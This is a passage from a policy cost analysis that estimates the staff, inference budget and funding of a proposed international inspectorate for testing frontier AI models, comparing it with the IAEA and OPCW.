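The rest of the $84 million pays for support staff, overheads, contracts and computing. IFP allows one support employee for every six to ten specialists, adds 10% for overheads, and then adds 10% of the result for contracts and 8% for computing. These rules produce a total of $74 million to $79 million, less than IFP's figure. A budget of $84 million would cover about 185 people, with one support employee for every four specialists.

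IFP's plan has nearly twice as many people developing tests and standards as monitoring AI and running tests, even though IFP expects tests to last for years. If AI agents did 80% of the monitoring and testing, and nobody had to check their work, the plan would need 118 specialists instead of 149, a 21% reduction. IFP also expects other US agencies to help build tests for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. An international inspectorate would have to build those tests itself or persuade states to supply them.

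The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* proposes a more expensive plan, an enlarged CAISI with 80 to 150 technical staff that would cost $67 million to $155 million a year. That is $840,000 to $1.03 million per technical employee, compared with about $560,000 in IFP's plan. Setting it up would cost another $155 million to $275 million, or $31 million to $55 million a year if spread over five years. The plan includes a computing centre able to resist attacks by foreign states, which the institute would need to hold models' weights safely. The centre probably accounts for much of the set-up cost.

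*A Financial Primer on a New International AI Organization* (Curl, 2024) reviews the budgets of 20 existing organisations and concludes that an international body enforcing AI standards would cost $50 million to $500 million a year. The range is wide because the existing organisations do very different work. Curl thinks political agreement would be harder to get than the money, since a country that can set standards with a few allies has little reason to defer to an agency.

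### Whether 8% is enough for computing

In IFP's equipped version, 8% comes to about $5.7 million a year. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration's AI Agenda* gives a similar figure for evaluation work, "millions of dollars a year". The Federation's plan for CAISI cites a secure cluster of 128 to 512 GPUs. Running them all year at $2.50 per GPU per hour would cost $2.8 million to $11.2 million.

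Whether $5.7 million is enough depends on how long the tasks are. An evaluation might have 150 tasks, with ten attempts at each and 100 million tokens per attempt. At GPT-6 Astra's prices, with the discount for reused input, each attempt would cost $195 and all 1,500 would cost $292,500. Trying out scaffolds on a tenth of the tasks would add about 50% to that. Having an agent read each log once, with about 5 million tokens of new text per log, would add $50 per attempt. The total is about $514,000 per model, so IFP's computing budget would pay for testing 11 models a year.

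The budget would cover many more evaluations if the tasks were shorter. At the $10 that UK AISI paid on average for its cyber tasks, the same 1,500 attempts would cost $15,000. But one automated search for jailbreaks on the scale of OpenAI's would cost $1.05 million to $1.75 million, or 18% to 31% of the budget. IFP's 8% is therefore reasonable for about ten thorough evaluations a year, or for many short ones, but too low for 30 thorough evaluations, which would cost about $15 million.

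### How many models, and at what cost per person

None of these plans shows how many testers and test designers an international body would need. The estimate below is a new calculation based on the evidence on hours, prices and test life, and on some assumptions. It covers 10, 30 and 100 evaluations a year because the number of models depends on which developers count as frontier companies.

Ten models a year is within Belfield's estimate of the number of frontier training runs. UK AISI tested about 14 a year between November 2023 and December 2025. Fully evaluating every major release at the current pace would mean testing closer to 30 models a year. OpenAI released GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra between April and November 2026, or about five a year. Six companies releasing at that rate would produce 30. Testing 100 models a year would mean going far beyond the frontier.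 Curl counts about 45 companies with the resources to build their own foundation models, and two models from each would make 90.

The cost per person depends partly on the grade of the post. OPCW's *Inspector (P-3)*, a job advertisement that closed in February 2026, lists pay of about $8,727 a month, or $105,000 a year. UNTalent's *Human Resources Officer* advertises a more senior P-4 post at $160,000 to $206,000 a year. The lower figure is a base salary of $90,970 plus a 75.6% adjustment for living costs in New York, the rate that the UN's pay commission, ICSC, set for 2026.

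These figures leave out the employer's other costs. IFP's $350,000 is a $195,200 salary plus about $155,000 for everything else. Adding the same $155,000 to P-4 pay gives $315,000 to $361,000, so $350,000 is a fair central figure for an international body too. For a P-3 inspector, the total is about $260,000.

Matching industry pay would cost far more. Salvador, Crovitz and Mahmood, in *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government*, report that the median software engineer at an AI company earns more than $500,000, which implies an all-in cost of at least $655,000 per engineer. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, put the pay of senior engineers working on frontier AI at $500,000 to $3 million.

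### Testers and test designers

For example, if an inspectorate runs 30 evaluations a year that take 2,000 hours each, and each tester spends 1,500 hours a year on evaluations and another 260 on training, meetings and travel, it needs 40 testers. If agents do 80% of the testing, it needs only eight. But if it also has 40 test designers, whose work agents can't do, the total staff falls from 80 to 48, a cut of only 40%.

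The 2,000 hours are close to 1.4 staff-years per model, the lowest of the earlier estimates for UK AISI. Eight testers are too few, because someone has to check the agents' work. If checking takes a quarter as long as doing the work, each evaluation still needs 800 human hours, and 30 evaluations need 16 testers.

The inspectorate would need 48 test designers to keep one test suite up to date in each of three areas: biology, cyberattack and AI research. Each suite costs $2 million and takes about 13,300 hours to build, so maintaining one takes 16 people if it lasts 6.6 months, as OpenAI's recent retirements suggest. Andersson Sundén and colleagues also expect inspection methods to need continuous revision, because AI abilities change on cycles of 6 to 24 months.

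If test suites go out of date because models improve, the inspectorate needs 48 designers whether it tests 10 models or 100. If suites have to be replaced because developers see the tasks while their models attempt them, more evaluations require more designers. The inspectorate would need about 145 designers for 30 evaluations a year if each suite could be used for only five or six models.

### What an international body adds

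A national institute can rely on its government's guards, courts and language, but an international one needs its own. The figures below are assumptions, chosen to show roughly how much each adds to the estimate.

The inspectorate would need 12 security staff to cover two posts day and night, one for the building and one for the computer network, because each post takes six people. Equipment would cost extra. For 2026, the OPCW (2025) put €1.75 million into a special fund for cybersecurity, business continuity and physical security. It has yet to finish improvements it began planning after demonstrators broke into its headquarters in 2021.

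The translation workload grows with the number of evaluations. If the inspectorate completes 30 evaluations a year, and translates a 15,000-word report on each from one of the UN's six official languages into the other five, it will have 2.25 million words to translate annually. At 2,000 checked words per person per day, that takes six people. Machine translation could reduce the number of staff needed, although a mistranslated threshold might start a dispute between governments.

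Staff on mixed-nationality teams are less interchangeable because states may object to a rival's citizens. If these objections ruled out a fifth of the testers for any given model, the inspectorate would need 25% more testers.

Developers and states will also appeal some findings. If they appeal a tenth, a fresh team has to repeat three of the 30 evaluations each year. Because the dispute may be about what the agents did, people should do all 2,000 hours of each repeat themselves, which takes four more staff.

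The next table adds one manager or support employee for every four technical staff, the ratio that IFP's $84 million implies. It also includes $3.8 million for outside organisations to run two uplift trials a year, as METR recommends, and $2 million for security equipment.

| | 10 evaluations | 30 evaluations | 100 evaluations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testers | 5 | 16 | 53 |
| Test designers | 48 | 48 | 48 |
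| Extra testers because of nationality limits | 1 | 4 | 13 |
| Appeals | 1 | 4 | 13 |
| Security | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Translation | 2 | 6 | 20 |
| Management and support | 14 | 18 | 32 |
| **Total staff** | **83** | **108** | **191** |
| Staff, at $350,000 each | $29 million | $38 million | $67 million |
| Inference | $5 million | $15 million | $50 million |
| Uplift trials and security equipment | $6 million | $6 million | $6 million |
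| **Total cost** | **$40 million** | **$59 million** | **$123 million** |
| Cost per evaluation | $4.0 million | $2.0 million | $1.2 million |
| Staff if people did all the testing | 95 | 146 | 316 |
| Cost if people did all the testing | $44 million | $72 million | $166 million |

At 30 evaluations, automation cuts staff by 26% and cost by about 18%. The saving is larger for an inspectorate that runs more evaluations, because testers make up more of its staff. Agents replace 12 people at 10 evaluations and 125 at 100.

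These totals assume that the inspectorate tests most models on developers' servers. A secure computing centre on the scale of the CAISI plan would add $31 million to $55 million a year for the first five years. The centre might pay for itself if testing on developers' servers meant that test suites had to be replaced after five or six models. In that case, the extra designers and their support staff would raise the total headcount from 108 to 229, at a cost of about $42 million a year.

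### Which inputs matter most

The next table changes one input at a time, starting from the 30-evaluation case with 108 staff and a cost of $59 million.

| Input and starting value | Cheaper setting | Result | Dearer setting | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test life, 6.6 months | 5 years | 54 staff, $40 million | 4 months | 148 staff, $73 million |
| Risk areas, 3 | 1 | 48 staff, $28 million | 5 | 168 staff, $90 million |
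| Share of testing done by agents, 80% | 95% | 101 staff, $56 million | None | 146 staff, $72 million |
| Hours per evaluation, 2,000 | 500 | 86 staff, $51 million | 4,200 | 141 staff, $70 million |
| Testing window, if designers can't help | 20 days | 122 staff, $64 million | 5 days | 146 staff, $72 million |
| Attempts per task, 10 | 5 | 108 staff, $51 million | 50 | 108 staff, $119 million |
| Pay of technical staff, $350,000 all-in | $260,000 | 108 staff, $52 million | $655,000 | 108 staff, $81 million |

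The number of risk areas and how long tests last affect staffing most. The five-area case corresponds to the five specific risks for which the EU AI Office sought outside help. States would set the number of areas in the founding agreement, so they could control the inspectorate's size more directly by limiting its scope than by investing in automation. Nobody can choose how long tests last, but if IFP is right that they last for years, the inspectorate would need only half the staff in the starting case.

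Raising the agents' share of testing from 80% to 95% would save only seven staff. Giving agents 80% of the test design, with the same checks, would save 36, almost as many as automating the testing did. But if better models also shortened the useful life of a test to four months, the saving would fall to 20.

The length of the testing window makes little difference to staffing if the 48 test designers can help during busy periods. If they can't, the inspectorate needs enough testers to work on several models at once. With 30 releases at random times in a year, capacity for five 20-day tests at once, or two five-day tests at once, would be enough on all but about 5% of days. A 20-day test takes five testers and a five-day test takes 20, so the inspectorate would need 25 testers for the longer window or 40 for the shorter one, before allowing for nationality limits.

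The number of attempts per task doesn't affect how many staff are needed as long as agents read the logs, but it can double the budget. An inspectorate could limit the expense by making fifty attempts only at the tasks where one success would be alarming.

Several of the more expensive settings could also occur together. An inspectorate that covered five areas, replaced its tests every four months and used no agents would need about 297 staff and $135 million a year for 30 evaluations.

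### Comparison with nuclear and chemical inspectors

In the starting case, the inspectorate would have 108 staff, compared with 848 in the IAEA's safeguards department in 2023. Only 20 of the 108 would routinely test models, whereas about a third of the IAEA's department regularly inspects sites. The inspectorate would reach the size of the IAEA's inspector corps, about 275 to 350 people, only if it tested around 100 models a year without automation or if several of the more expensive settings applied at once.

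These figures cover model testing but not permanent inspectors at developers' offices. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, 30 American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory for 13 years, according to Andersson Sundén and colleagues. Teams of that size at five AI developers would require 150 people, more than the total staff in the starting case.

The OPCW's budget is a useful check on the cost. The organisation has budgeted €33.2 million for verification in 2026 and plans 210 inspections of chemical plants. That comes to at most €158,000 per inspection, since the money also pays for other verification. In 2027 it plans 31 more inspections and €1 million more for verification, or about €31,000 per extra inspection. By comparison, an extra AI evaluation would cost about $0.9 million once the inspectorate was running, because each one requires hundreds of hours of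 human work and half a million dollars of inference.

The same budget suggests that $59 million is too low for a full international organisation. Verification takes only 40% of the OPCW's €82.9 million, and the rest goes on international cooperation, administration and other costs. In the starting case, technical staff, inference and uplift trials cost $44 million. If that were also 40% of the total, the inspectorate would need about $110 million. Offering states help with using AI in return for joining, as Belfield proposes, could push the budget towards this figure.

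Health insurance for retired staff can also become expensive. The IAEA owes an estimated €409 million for it and has set nothing aside. That is about €160,000 per current employee, and a similar promise to 108 people would eventually cost about €17 million.

### Who would pay

Curl suggests that an enforcement body could charge developers for audits. He estimates that about 45 companies paying $200,000 each would bring in $10 million a year, but those figures multiply to $9 million, which is 15% of the $59 million budget. To cover the full budget, each company would have to pay $1.3 million. Curl notes that listed companies in the United States spend an average of $2.2 million complying with one set of financial reporting rules, so most large developers could afford this. A flat fee would be hardest on small developers, who are also the least likely to build a dangerous model.

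Fees would have to be compulsory. Curl argues that an AI organisation should be able to do its core work without voluntary contributions, because its decisions will probably anger the United States or China. He cites the World Health Organization, which gets more than 75% of its budget from voluntary contributions and has faced criticism for trying to please donors. States could pay according to how much AI they develop, as members of the International Maritime Organization pay according to the tonnage of their merchant fleets.

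An AI inspectorate would need a cash reserve because states can be late with even compulsory payments. In November 2025, 32 states were behind on their contributions to the OPCW, which aims to hold €8 million to €9 million in reserve, about a tenth of what its members owe each year. At the same proportion, an AI inspectorate would need a reserve of about $6 million before it opened. A larger reserve would be sensible, since a government unhappy with a finding might withhold its payment.

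### Pooling the staff of national institutes

Two national institutes, UK AISI and CAISI, together have about 130 technical staff, more than the 72 specialists an inspectorate would need for the starting case of 30 evaluations. Those staff have work to do for their own governments, so the inspectorate could use only part of their time.

Test design is the easiest work to share. In Belfield's plan, institutes in an international network could specialise, for instance with one concentrating on biological risks and another on how models work internally. Five institutes that each maintained their own test suites in all three areas would need 240 designers in total, compared with 48 for one shared set. Developers would benefit too, since Belfield expects them to object to waiting through repeated tests that produce the same evidence.

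If national institutes supplied all 48 designers, the inspectorate's own staff would fall from 108 to 48 and its budget from $59 million to about $38 million. Governments would still pay the designers' salaries, so total spending would fall only to the extent that institutes stopped duplicating each other's tests.

States outside the network might reject the results. The network that Belfield described in 2024 had 11 members and did not include China. Chinese officials would have little reason to accept a finding based on tests by British and American institutes, and vice versa. Andersson Sundén and colleagues examined 33 arms control treaties and found that multilateral agreements used inspectors from an institution 47% of the time, compared with 5% for bilateral ones. They argue that findings from a neutral secretariat are harder to dismiss as political.

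Specialisation also makes the inspectorate dependent on a single institute for each area. If the only institute that builds biology tests lost its funding, or its government withdrew it during a dispute, the inspectorate would have no current biology tests within months. Assigning each area to two institutes in different countries would take 96 designers and cost governments another $17 million a year. The inspectorate could then run both suites on the same model and investigate any conflicting results.
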